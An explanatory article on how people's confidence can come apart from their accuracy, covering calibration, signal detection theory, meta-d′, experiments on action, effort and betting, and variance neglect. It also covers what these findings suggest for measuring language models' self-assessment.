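# When confidence and accuracy come apart in people, and what this predicts for language models' self-assessment

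## What is confidence, and how is it compared with accuracy?

In psychology, confidence is a person's sense of how likely their answer is to be correct. It usually rises and falls with accuracy, but not always, for example in memories of hearing shocking news. Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, questioned 54 students at Duke University on 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks on the United States. Each student described how they had heard the news, and also an ordinary event from the days before, such as a party or a sports game. One, six or 32 weeks later, they answered the same questions again. Their accounts of the two events had become inconsistent with their first reports by about the same amount. It counted as an inconsistency if, for example, a student first reported being with Mike and later with Sue. But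 the students' belief that they were remembering correctly stayed high for the news and fell only for the ordinary event.

*A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) found the same gap over a much longer period. Ten years after the attacks, only about 60% of the details people gave matched what they had written in the first week. Their confidence was still high, but it was practically unrelated to how consistent they were (a correlation of 0.07). Both studies measured consistency because neither could check what had really happened to each person that morning. Someone can be consistently wrong, but when two reports contradict each other, at least one is false, so this much inconsistency means that some of the reports contained errors.

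Confidence is a graded estimate or signal that one's own answer is correct. It can show in a stated number, a bet, or the choice to answer rather than abstain. Each answer has its own confidence, but accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so comparing the two takes many answers. A confidence-accuracy dissociation occurs when one condition produces higher confidence than another with equal or lower accuracy. The definition compares conditions because a rating of 4 on a five-point scale isn't too high or too low by itself. But if people give 4 in one condition and 3 in another while getting equally many answers right, something other than accuracy is affecting the ratings.

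### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten quiz questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and get seven right.

| | Stated confidence | Number of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 10 | 7 |
| Ben | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 90% | 4 | 1 |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that level of confidence. Ana is perfectly calibrated, because she rated every answer at 70% and 70% of them were correct. But her ratings can't help her decide which answers to look up, because the right and wrong ones all have the same rating. Ben is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 70%. But he gave his lower rating to only four answers, and those four include all three of his mistakes. Ben therefore has good discrimination,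 which means that his confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Ana has one group and no gap, so her ECE is 0. Ben has no gap at 100%, but at 90% he got one of four answers right, or 25%, which is a gap of 65 points. That group holds four of his ten answers, so his ECE is 0.4 × 65, or 26 points, usually written 0.26.

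Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Ana's confidence is the same for every answer, so her AUROC is 0.5. Ben's seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 18 pairs and the ratings tie in the other three, so his AUROC is 19.5/21, or about 0.93.

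Ben's fault is much easier to repair than Ana's. Anyone who knows his record can read his "90%" as "25%" and get well-calibrated numbers. Relabelling can't help with Ana, because her ratings don't separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair of imaginary large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) to argue that ECE, a standard measure in machine learning, gives the better score to the wrong one. Real systems tend to fall between the two. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, show that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was overconfident on multiple-choice questions and had an AUROC of 0.778.

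These comparisons require a confidence rating for each answer. If Ben had only said beforehand that he was good at quizzes, nobody could tell whether he tends to give high ratings or fails to notice his mistakes. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) criticize studies for this problem when they compare one overall self-rating with a test score, including Kruger and Dunning's well-known work on poor performers who overrate themselves.

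### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory explains how a single quantity inside a person could produce both an answer and a confidence rating. Suppose an observer must judge whether a cloud of faint dots is drifting left or right. The theory assumes that each display produces one number in the observer, called the evidence, with positive values favouring right. Perception is noisy, so the same display gives different numbers on different occasions. Suppose these numbers follow a bell curve centred on +1 for rightward displays and one centred on −1 for leftward displays, each with a standard deviation of 1. Because the curves overlap, the evidence sometimes favours the wrong direction, and the observer makes a mistake.

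Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, here 2. It measures how well the observer can tell the displays apart. The decision threshold (psychologists also call it a criterion) is the value above which the observer answers "right". With the threshold at 0, the observer is correct on 84% of the displays of either kind. An observer who loses money for every false "right" might move the threshold up to 0.5, and would then catch 69% of the rightward displays while wrongly answering "right" to 7% of the leftward ones. The answers have changed and d′ hasn't. Experimenters can recover it from the two rates alone:

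d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of rightward displays that the observer calls "right", and the false-alarm rate is the share of leftward displays that the observer calls "right". The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. For the cautious observer, z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate is 0.5 − (−1.5), which is again 2.

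Confidence ratings come from further thresholds on the same scale. Suppose the threshold for left or right is back at 0, and the observer says "sure" whenever the evidence lies beyond +1 or −1 and "unsure" when it is closer to 0. That observer will say "sure" on 52% of displays and be correct on 96% of those, against 72% of the rest. If the observer then relaxes the outer thresholds to +0.5 and −0.5, "sure" covers 76% of displays, while the left-or-right answers stay exactly as they were and accuracy stays at 84%. So a shift of thresholds is enough for a dissociation, with no change at all in what the person perceives. (Another route is to leave the thresholds alone when the evidence becomes more variable, an error that researchers call variance neglect.)

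This picture also shows a weakness in AUROC: discrimination will look better on easier tasks just because there is more evidence to go on. In the extreme case, when d′ is 0, every correct answer is a fluke, and self-knowledge cannot separate the flukes from the mistakes. A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, who loses no information between answering and rating, would need to produce the real observer's confidence ratings. Since the two measures have the same units, we can divide meta-d′ by d′. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost in the confidence judgement.

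*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the measure to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, one of which was judging whether a sentence was missing a "the". The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks and closely followed d′, but the ratios didn't differ significantly. The differences in AUROC were therefore probably due to how hard the tasks were, not to differences in self-knowledge.

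The ratio has its own problems. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on data from six large experiments and found that none was perfect and many depended strongly on task performance. Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two options. Cacioli argues that calculating the ratio for open-ended questions anyway gives a value near 1 regardless of the model's confidence. Most studies of language models therefore report AUROC or a similar measure, but a difference in AUROC between easy and hard conditions doesn't mean much without further checks.

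### First-order and second-order accounts

In signal detection theory as described so far, the evidence that picks the answer also sets the confidence. That is a first-order account, and it has a strict consequence. The observer answers "right" because the evidence favours right, so confidence in the answer can't fall below 50%, and the observer can never conclude that the answer was probably a mistake. But people do reach that conclusion, quickly and often, in simple laboratory tasks. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, add that ratios of meta-d′ to d′ above 1 turn up routinely in human data, which shouldn't happen if confidence has only the decision's own evidence to draw on. (The inventors of meta-d′ had suggested that such ratios might be artefacts of estimation.)

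Fleming and Daw compare three models in which confidence is the probability that the chosen answer is correct, given the information available to the person. They write $X_{act}$ for the evidence used to make the choice and $X_{conf}$ for the evidence used to rate confidence.

- In the first-order model the two are identical.
- In the post-decisional model, $X_{conf} = X_{act} + X_{new}$, where $X_{new}$ is post-decisional evidence, meaning evidence that the person processes after making the choice. With the dots above, a reading of +0.2 leads to the answer "right" with 60% confidence. If a second reading of −0.9 comes in after the button press, confidence in "right" drops to 20%, and the observer has detected a probable error.
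- In the second-order model, $X_{conf}$ and $X_{act}$ are two partly separate readings of the same display, correlated but each with its own noise. Rating one's own answer is then much like rating a colleague's. There is a separate view of the dots, there is the answer itself, and there is some knowledge of how reliable the answerer tends to be.

An odd result of the second-order model is that the answer itself counts as evidence. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, $X_{conf}$ is exactly 0, favouring neither side, yet confidence is still around 70% because the answerer is usually right. People should therefore separate their right answers from their wrong ones better when they rate confidence after answering than before. Siedlecka and colleagues had found this in an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw learned of after developing their simulations.

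How much the accounts differ in practice depends on how separate the two readings are. When the readings are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one. Some patterns also fit all the accounts. For example, confidence typically rises with the strength of the stimulus when people are correct and falls with it when they are wrong. All three models produce this pattern, including the one that cannot detect errors, so it doesn't by itself show that people are checking their own work.

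### Where a language model's confidence shows

A language model is a neural network that continues text, which it reads and writes as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The token log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token it wrote. It is 0 for a probability of 1, about −0.7 for one half, and about −4.6 for one in a hundred. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often average the tokens' log-probabilities.

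Two stages of training shape these probabilities. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a grader (people, another model or an automatic check) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After both stages, a probability may therefore reflect what earned reward as well as how text is likely to continue.

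Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways. The first is the log-probability of the answer. It is finely graded, but it depends on wording, so "Paris" and "The answer is Paris" have different probabilities even though they make the same claim. Cacioli, who uses this measure, calls it a measure of fluency that depends partly on the quality of the answer and partly on the model's general habits of phrasing. The second is verbal confidence, the number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. This is what users see, and it can be coarse. Cacioli cites work by Dai in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, and Steyvers and Peters report that measures based on token probabilities consistently distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than verbal ones do. The third is behaviour, such as abstaining (declining to answer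 when that option is available) or accepting a bet. These measures can disagree, and the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes one such disagreement.

The first-order account also applies to language models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes it as the view that verbal confidence simply reads out the log-probabilities. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) concludes, as Fleming and Daw did for people, that this account leaves no basis for treating the chosen answer as an error. If a model always writes its most probable token, its answer has the highest confidence by definition. A low log-probability could still mark the answer as doubtful, but not as worse than the alternatives. A second-order account requires some further evaluation of the answer, and researchers have begun to look for one inside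 the models.

Researchers have two main tools for this, and both work on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the answer is correct, from the activations. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to test its effect.

### What counts as a counterpart in a model

People and language models can show similar confidence for unrelated reasons, so something in a model has to pass four tests before it counts as the counterpart of a human mechanism.

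The behavioural pattern has to be the same in people and models. If a manipulation raises people's confidence without changing their accuracy, the corresponding manipulation should do the same to a model. General overconfidence is weak evidence of a match because too many things can cause it.

Some internal process must also be able to produce that signature. A second-order mechanism, for instance, needs information about the answer's quality that the log-probability doesn't contain, and a probe can help show whether that information is present.

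A probe can't show that the model uses the information it detects, because activations may contain information that has no effect on the output. The evidence should therefore include a causal test, in which researchers steer or remove the signal and check whether confidence changes as expected under the proposed mechanism, ideally while the answers stay the same.

Finally, we have to rule out simpler explanations, including some that apply to language models but hardly arise with people in a laboratory. Pretraining text is full of people expressing doubt and certainty, and a model may reproduce their phrasing without evaluating its own answer. Steyvers and Peters also point out that developers tune models towards answers people prefer, and that people tend to prefer answers without expressions of uncertainty. This tuning alone could make a model sound confident.

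Marking errors can also mislead. In an earlier version of the study, Cacioli reported that among four models, the less accurate models had more informative confidence. But the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. After the correction, the relation weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

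A counterpart is established when the evidence passes all four tests. It is plausible when models show the behavioural signature but at least one other test is unresolved. It is unsupported when the signature is missing or a simpler explanation accounts for it.

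## When does confidence reflect readiness to act?

People use their confidence to decide what to do. For example, a walker who doubts that the ice on a pond will hold walks around the pond instead of crossing it. Readiness to act is how prepared someone is to commit to an answer or action, and it depends on habits, rewards and the consequences of being wrong, as well as on the chance of being right. If confidence is purely an estimate of that chance, the other factors matter only afterwards, when the walker decides whether the chance is good enough. But the confidence people report may also reflect some of their readiness to act. If so, they could become surer of an answer because they are about to act on it, or already have, without becoming more accurate.

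### A threshold for acting

Suppose that acting brings a gain *b* if the answer is right and a loss *c* if it is wrong, while doing nothing brings neither. If *p* is the probability of being right, acting yields *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is above zero when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

In a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer and takes away 3 for a wrong one, a contestant should answer only when more than 75% sure. If a wrong answer loses just 1 point, the threshold falls to 50%. A contestant who is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering in the first quiz and gain 0.2 in the second, so the same confidence should lead them to answer only in the second.

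An action alone doesn't reveal a belief. In *Perceptual decision confidence is sensitive to forgone physical effort expenditure*, Turner, Angdias and colleagues (2021) describe earlier experiments in which people answered by moving a hand towards one of two targets. When the targets were farther apart, people switched targets mid-movement less often. They may have felt surer of their first answer, or they may have been just as unsure but unwilling to make the extra effort to switch. Likewise, a language model may abstain from answering because its training rewarded abstaining, whatever its confidence.

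Researchers can learn more by varying the penalty for a mistake. If the contestant answers when a mistake loses 1 point but not when it loses 2, their confidence is probably between 50% and 67%. Researchers can also ask for the probability itself and reward honesty. Turner and colleagues told people that they would score 100 × [1 − (correct − confidence)²] points for each answer, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule, people get the highest expected score by reporting their real confidence. For example, someone who is really 70% sure can expect 79 points by saying 70% but only 75 by saying 90%.

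### Can false confidence pay?

Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, argue that natural selection can favour overconfidence. In their model, two individuals want the same resource. Each compares its own strength with an error-prone estimate of the other's, and claims the resource if it believes it is stronger. If only one makes a claim, it gets the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one gets the resource. An individual that overrates itself loses more fights, but it also takes resources that a more realistic one would have given up to a weaker or hesitant rival. When the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting, the gains are larger than the losses and overconfidence spreads through the population.

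The rule for acting helps explain this result. Suppose the resource is worth 10, a fight takes 2 from each side, and the rival is certain to make a claim. The winner then gains 8 and the loser loses 2, so fighting is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 2/(8 + 2), or 20%. An individual with a 30% chance should fight, since it gains 1 on average. But individuals in the model claim only when they think they are stronger than the rival, which sets the threshold at 50%. With an accurate belief, this individual would walk away from a fight worth having, but it would make a claim if it overrated its strength enough to think it was the stronger one.

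Critics reply that a lower threshold for fighting would work just as well as overconfidence. An individual that knows it has a 30% chance of winning, and fights whenever its chance is above 20%, behaves in the same profitable way without believing anything false. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett had already made the general point that a creature can follow a cautious policy without believing that danger is likely. Marshall and colleagues, in *On Evolutionary Explanations of Cognitive Biases* (2013), argue that explanations of overconfidence must distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes.

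Accurate beliefs also work better when the stakes change. If a fight over the same resource costs 8, the threshold rises to 80%. An individual that knows its chance of winning is 30% now backs off. One that has the same chance but believes it is 60%, and still fights whenever it thinks it is stronger, loses 5 on average. A false belief could still have an advantage if individuals can't adjust their thresholds, or if looking confident scares off rivals, but these are extra assumptions that the model doesn't establish for people. Natural selection acts on behaviour, and in many situations a false belief with a strict threshold produces the same behaviour as an accurate belief with a loose one. Experimenters therefore have to measure confidence as well as action to find out whether human confidence includes readiness to act.

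### Signs of readiness in a confidence report

Three findings would suggest that a confidence report contains readiness to act:

- Changing the action changes confidence while accuracy stays put.
- Confidence rises after a commitment, although no new evidence has come in.
- Confidence predicts whether someone commits to an answer, beyond what it says about whether the answer is correct.

Researchers can look for all of these in language models too, since none requires muscles. But none is conclusive, because an action can also be evidence of whether an answer is correct. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, a person's own answer is a clue to whether it is right. A quick, smooth key press may be another, since easy decisions tend to be both fast and correct. If an experimenter tampers with such clues, the confidence of someone who relies on them will be less accurate, but it will still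 be an estimate of correctness.

Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, tested whether confidence predicts commitment when accuracy is equal. People judged the average colour of a group of shapes. They were equally accurate on two kinds of display, but less confident on the kind with more mixed colours. When they could look at more evidence before answering, they did so more often for the mixed displays. Accuracy can't explain this difference, so confidence probably affected how soon people were willing to commit. Confidence would have the same effect if it were a mistaken estimate of correctness. Testing whether action also affects confidence requires experiments that interfere with the action.

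### Interfering with the action

Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, did this by stimulating the brain. In their first experiment, 17 people saw two patches of visual noise for 33 milliseconds and said which one contained a striped pattern. They answered "left" with the left hand and "right" with the right hand, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On every trial, a magnetic pulse through the skull disrupted the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, on one side of the brain. Each side mainly controls the opposite hand, so the pulse affected the area for either the hand that gave the answer or the other hand. It came either 100 milliseconds after the patches appeared or just after the answer. A second experiment, with 18 people, used a single horizontal or vertical pattern in the middle of the screen to rule out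 the possibility that the pulse had simply drawn attention to the left or right.

The side of the pulse had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment. But people were normally more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and this gap was smaller when the pulse hit the area for the unused hand. It shrank by roughly 0.2 points in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell as well. In another 17 people, pulses to the primary motor cortex, which is more closely tied to the movement itself, did nothing to confidence. (That may not hold for every kind of judgement. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation-Induced Motor Cortex Activity Influences Visual Awareness Judgments* found that stimulating the same area affected people's ratings of how clearly they had seen something.)

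The premotor cortex therefore seems to contribute to confidence, but it isn't clear that it does so through readiness to act. The pulse might have strengthened the plan to answer with the other hand, and competition between the two plans might have made people less sure. But that should also have made them less sure of their wrong answers, and their confidence in those tended to rise. Fleming and colleagues also suggest that the pulse may have made the ratings noisier, which would pull the ratings of right and wrong answers towards the middle. This better fits the shrinking gap between the two. It would mean that the pulse impaired discrimination, and that the premotor cortex normally helps people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

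The results differ for small muscle movements. Gajdos, Fleming and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence*, recorded the electrical activity of thumb muscles while 19 people judged whether a faint pattern was vertical or horizontal and answered by pressing a key with one thumb or the other. In about 17% of the 11,471 trials analysed, one thumb twitched before the answer, but too weakly to press its key. People were about 0.15 points more confident on these trials, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their accuracy showed no overall difference, although the study could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven percentage points or more.

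Confidence was higher by the same amount whether the twitch was in the answering thumb or the other one. If the twitches had raised confidence by showing readiness to give the chosen answer, only those in the answering thumb should have had this effect. Speed doesn't explain the result, since answers with a twitch were slower, averaging 780 milliseconds against 626 for those without. Gajdos and colleagues suggest that people may treat a twitch as a mistake caught in time, which would make them more sure of the final answer. But the experimenters didn't cause the twitches, so something else may have produced both the twitches and the higher confidence.

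Turner and colleagues could draw a firmer conclusion about cause and effect, because they set the effort themselves. Their 42 participants judged which of two flickering squares was brighter and answered by squeezing a grip in the left or right hand. Each answer required 20%, 40% or 60% of their maximum force. The required force varied at random and appeared on the screen only after the squeeze had begun, so it couldn't have influenced the choice. Accuracy was practically the same at all three levels (81.1%, 81.0% and 81.8%), but confidence was 0.91 points higher after the hardest squeeze than after the lightest, on a scale from 0 to 100. The middle level made no significant difference.

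This is the clearest case of an action changing confidence without changing accuracy. When people had to squeeze hard, they were more likely to run out of time if they started late, so the remaining answers could have been the quicker and more confident ones. But the effect remained when Turner and colleagues matched response times and the number of missed answers across effort levels. They compare it to the sunk cost effect, the tendency to stick with something because one has already invested in it. People may take their effort as a sign that the answer is right. They also watched a bar rise on the screen as they squeezed, which may have contributed to the effect.

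Effort doesn't seem to raise confidence in general. Hagura, Esmaily and Bahrami (2023), in *Does decision confidence reflect effort?*, had 20 people hold a robotic handle still with the right hand while they watched moving dots. On half of the trials, the handle pushed away with a force of 6 newtons, about the weight of 600 grams. They then gave the direction of the dots with the left hand. Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between trials with and without the force. This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues, because the effort here came before the answer and had nothing to do with giving it. The result suggests that effort affects confidence only when it is part of giving the answer.

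Giving an answer may raise confidence even when it takes little effort. *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* compared ordinary key presses with conditions in which people made movements tied to the display and never explicitly chose an answer. The experimenters inferred their choices from what they reported during the task. Signals from responding made people more confident but no better at telling when they were right.

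All of these effects are small. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, being correct raised confidence by about 14 points even on the hard trials, 15 times as much as the hardest squeeze did. In Gajdos and colleagues' data, being correct added 0.60 points, while a twitch added 0.15. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev (2026) similarly concludes that cues such as effort probably have little influence in most current perception experiments, which use carefully controlled stimuli. Rahnev also notes that several of these findings rest on one or a few papers and haven't always been replicated independently.

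Response times, which should be one of the most useful cues from action, give more reason for doubt. If people generally judged their answers by how fast they gave them, response times should track confidence whenever confidence and accuracy diverge. Rahnev reports that they track confidence in some studies and accuracy in others.

### Before and after a bet

Rahnev expects cues other than the sensory evidence to matter more in everyday judgements, which involve much more than a flash of stripes. Betting is a good case to study because people commit real money at a definite moment. It also shows that people can be willing to act even when they think they will probably be wrong. At odds of 4 to 1, a winning $2 bet makes a profit of $8 and a losing one loses $2, so a bettor needs to give the horse only a 20% chance of winning to expect to break even.

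In *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time*, Knox and Inkster (1968) asked people at a Canadian racetrack to rate their horse's chance of winning on a scale from 1 to 7. They questioned 69 people just before they placed a $2 bet and 72 others just after. The median rating rose from 3.48 before the bet to 4.81 after it, or from roughly a "fair" chance to nearly a "good" one. Placing a bet doesn't change a horse's chance of winning, and very little news about the race could have arrived in between. On its face, confidence rose after commitment without new evidence.

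Knox and Inkster explained it with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with what they have done. After paying for a bet, a person can reduce that discomfort by becoming more confident in the horse. Other explanations are possible. Different people answered before and after betting, and some of those still in the queue may have had doubts that would have led them to change horses or leave. Bettors may also have reviewed the horse's strengths again after paying, and confidence can change when people process more evidence after a choice.

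*Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (Walker, Arrowood and Younger, 1977) makes the second of these explanations less likely. The researchers interviewed visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition, a large annual fair, just before or just after the visitors agreed to play a game of chance. They found the same effect, although players of such games have no form or past results to think over. The earlier ratings could still have been lower because they included people who were about to drop out. To rule that out, experimenters would have to choose at random who gets to commit and then question everyone, including those who would have backed out.

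If commitment raises confidence, a larger commitment might raise it more. Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, tested this with 129 bettors at a racetrack in Charleston, West Virginia. They again found higher confidence after the bet, but no significant relation between confidence and whether the bet was below or above $5. An accurate estimator wouldn't show such a relation either. At fixed odds, a bet five times as large multiplies both the gain and the loss by five, so *c*/(*b* + *c*) stays the same. The result doesn't support the idea that confidence grows with the stakes, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the bettors chose their own stakes and $5 may matter much more to one person than to another.

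## Why can stronger evidence raise confidence but not accuracy?

In the experiments on squeezing and betting, people's confidence changed although the evidence for their answer stayed the same. Experimenters can also separate confidence from accuracy by changing only the evidence. Suppose someone has to say which of two overlapping patterns is stronger. Making the stronger pattern more visible raises accuracy, and making the weaker one more visible lowers it. If an experimenter does both by the right amounts, people get as many answers right as before but usually become more confident.

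Rahnev calls this an overall-strength manipulation, because it makes the whole stimulus stronger without favouring either answer. Well over 50 studies in the past 15 years have reported confidence-accuracy dissociations in perception, and more of them use this method than any other. Some experimenters strengthen both options directly. Others strengthen the signal while making it more variable, for example by raising the contrast of several striped patches and varying their angles more.

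### Two patterns in one circle

In *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) showed 24 students a small circle for 33 milliseconds. The circle contained two striped patterns, one tilted left and one tilted right, mixed with visual noise. The students said which pattern had the higher contrast, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

In one set of displays, the weaker pattern had 35% of the contrast of the stronger one, the target. In the other set it had 70%, so it competed more with the target. To match accuracy between the sets, a computer adjusted the target's contrast relative to the noise for each student, aiming for 84% correct answers in both. The 70% set needed a stronger target to reach that level, so both of its patterns stood out more from the noise. Koizumi and colleagues also made a harder version of each set by reducing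 the target's contrast relative to the noise by 30%.

Over 960 trials, average confidence was 2.42 for the strong displays and 2.17 for the weak ones, but d′ did not differ overall. However, the harder version of the task lowered d′ by 0.77 for weak displays and only 0.47 for strong ones, so the students did slightly better with strong displays when the task was hard and slightly worse when it was easy. The rise in confidence didn't differ significantly between the two levels of difficulty, so these small differences in performance probably didn't cause it.

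The same students then had to press a key quickly when they saw one tilt and hold back for the other. Strong displays made the students more willing to press but didn't help them tell the tilts apart. Koizumi and colleagues suggest that confidence may encourage action in general. Strong displays may instead encourage action directly, whatever the person's confidence.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with moving dots, the strong displays raised accuracy as well, so they left out the five of 19 students with the largest differences in d′. Among the other 14, the gap in confidence was only 0.04 points. This is weak evidence by itself, but other laboratories have repeatedly found the effect with dots, stripes and other stimuli.

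Stronger stimuli don't always raise confidence. In the colour experiment by Desender, Boldt and Yeung, people were less confident about the more mixed displays, although a stronger average colour made up for the mixing. Rahnev describes a similar result from Spence and colleagues, who asked people whether a cloud of rising dots drifted slightly to the left or right of vertical. Widening the range of directions lowered confidence, even though a larger average tilt kept accuracy the same. People may give little weight to extreme colours, or treat a messy display as a sign of a difficult question, but neither explanation has been established.

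### Counting only the evidence for the chosen answer

According to the positive-evidence account, the best-known explanation for the usual effect, people compare both options to choose an answer but base their confidence only on the evidence for the option they chose. If both patterns become stronger, confidence therefore rises whichever one they choose. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) describes a related idea, that people set their confidence thresholds as if they were detecting something. They would then be judging how clearly they saw the chosen pattern rather than how much stronger it was than the other.

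The idea came from a 2012 experiment by Zylberberg and colleagues, which measured how random fluctuations in a display affected people's answers and confidence. Fluctuations in favour of either option affected the answers, but only those in favour of the chosen option affected confidence.

Rahnev tested the account with a simulation in which an observer decides which of two circles contains more dots. The observer's reading of each circle is drawn from a bell curve centred on the true number of dots, with a standard deviation of 15. The observer chooses the circle with the higher reading. Under the positive-evidence rule, the observer is "sure" when the higher reading is above 110. Under a rule that uses both readings, the observer is "sure" when the higher reading exceeds the lower by more than 15.

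| Dots in the two circles | Correct answers | "Sure" under the positive-evidence rule | "Sure" under the difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 80 | 83% | 27% | 64% |
| 100 and 99 | 52% | 43% | 48% |

The positive-evidence rule makes the observer more confident when comparing 100 dots with 99, which is nearly impossible, than when comparing 100 with 80. Circles with 100 and 99 dots each have a good chance of producing a reading above 110, but a circle with 80 dots rarely does. Real people are less confident when the numbers are close, as the difference rule predicts.

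The simulation is a strong objection to the strict version of the account, in which the losing option doesn't count at all. Someone who only gave the losing option less weight might avoid the mistake. Rahnev notes that at least one model comparison failed to support this milder version, though it remains possible.

The strict version of the positive-evidence rule also predicts that making a task easier raises confidence in both right and wrong answers, but people's confidence in their wrong answers typically falls. In *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2023) compared more than a dozen models on existing data. The positive-evidence model ranked 12th and 11th on two experiments but second on a third, in which confidence in wrong answers did rise as the task got easier.

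The rule that people base their confidence only on evidence for the option they chose has made one surprising prediction that held up. *Heuristic use of perceptual evidence leads to dissociation* (Maniscalco, Peters and Lau, 2016) tested it by keeping one option's contrast fixed and varying the other's. As the varying option gets stronger, people tell the two apart better. But the rule predicts that when they choose the fixed option, their confidence will become worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The experiment confirmed this. Because the prediction was surprising, the result is a good reason to take the rule seriously, unless other rules predict the same result.

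Other rules can at least produce the basic bias. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* (Mazor and colleagues) describes two models of rational observers that show it without any shortcut. Their confidence is the probability of being correct, given the same noisy evidence they used for the answer. But none of the models explained why people who had to detect a bright stimulus became more confident that it was there when another stimulus was unusually dark.

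### One threshold for unlike conditions

Rahnev considers variance neglect (not adjusting confidence enough when the evidence becomes more variable) a more promising explanation for most of these dissociations. Suppose that in a weak condition the evidence follows bell curves centred on +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left", each with a standard deviation of 1. In a strong condition, the centres move to +1 and −1 and the standard deviation doubles to 2. The curves overlap by the same amount, so the observer is correct on 69% of trials in both conditions.

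If the observer says "sure" whenever the evidence is above +1 or below −1, they will say it on 38% of trials in the weak condition and 66% in the strong one. The doubled evidence passes a threshold more often, but it doesn't show which answer is correct any better. At a reading of exactly +1, "right" has a 73% chance of being correct in the weak condition but only 62% in the strong one. To be equally sure in both conditions, the observer would have to move the thresholds to +2 and −2 in the strong condition, and would then say "sure" on 38% of trials there too.

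This can happen even when people take some account of how noisy their evidence is, as experiments have found they do. An observer who moves the thresholds only halfway, to +1.5 and −1.5, still says "sure" on 51% of the strong trials. Zylberberg et al. (2014) connect the error to economic decisions, where people also tend to ignore how variable a set of outcomes is.

Variance neglect also predicts that noise can make people less accurate and more confident at once. If the centres stay at +0.5 and −0.5 while the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, accuracy falls from 69% to 60%. With the original thresholds, "sure" answers rise from 38% to 63%. Rahnev describes a study in which magnetic pulses to the visual cortex lowered d′ while raising confidence. Electrical stimulation of a motion-sensitive area in monkeys had a similar effect. In both cases, the researchers argued that the stimulation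 had added noise to the brain's representations.

Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, added noise through the display. In an ordinary display of moving dots, a fixed share of the dots move together. In their volatile displays, that share varied randomly from one video frame to the next, around the same average. They recorded from motion-sensitive brain areas in monkeys and estimated that volatility barely changed the average evidence but made it more variable, mostly when the motion was weak.

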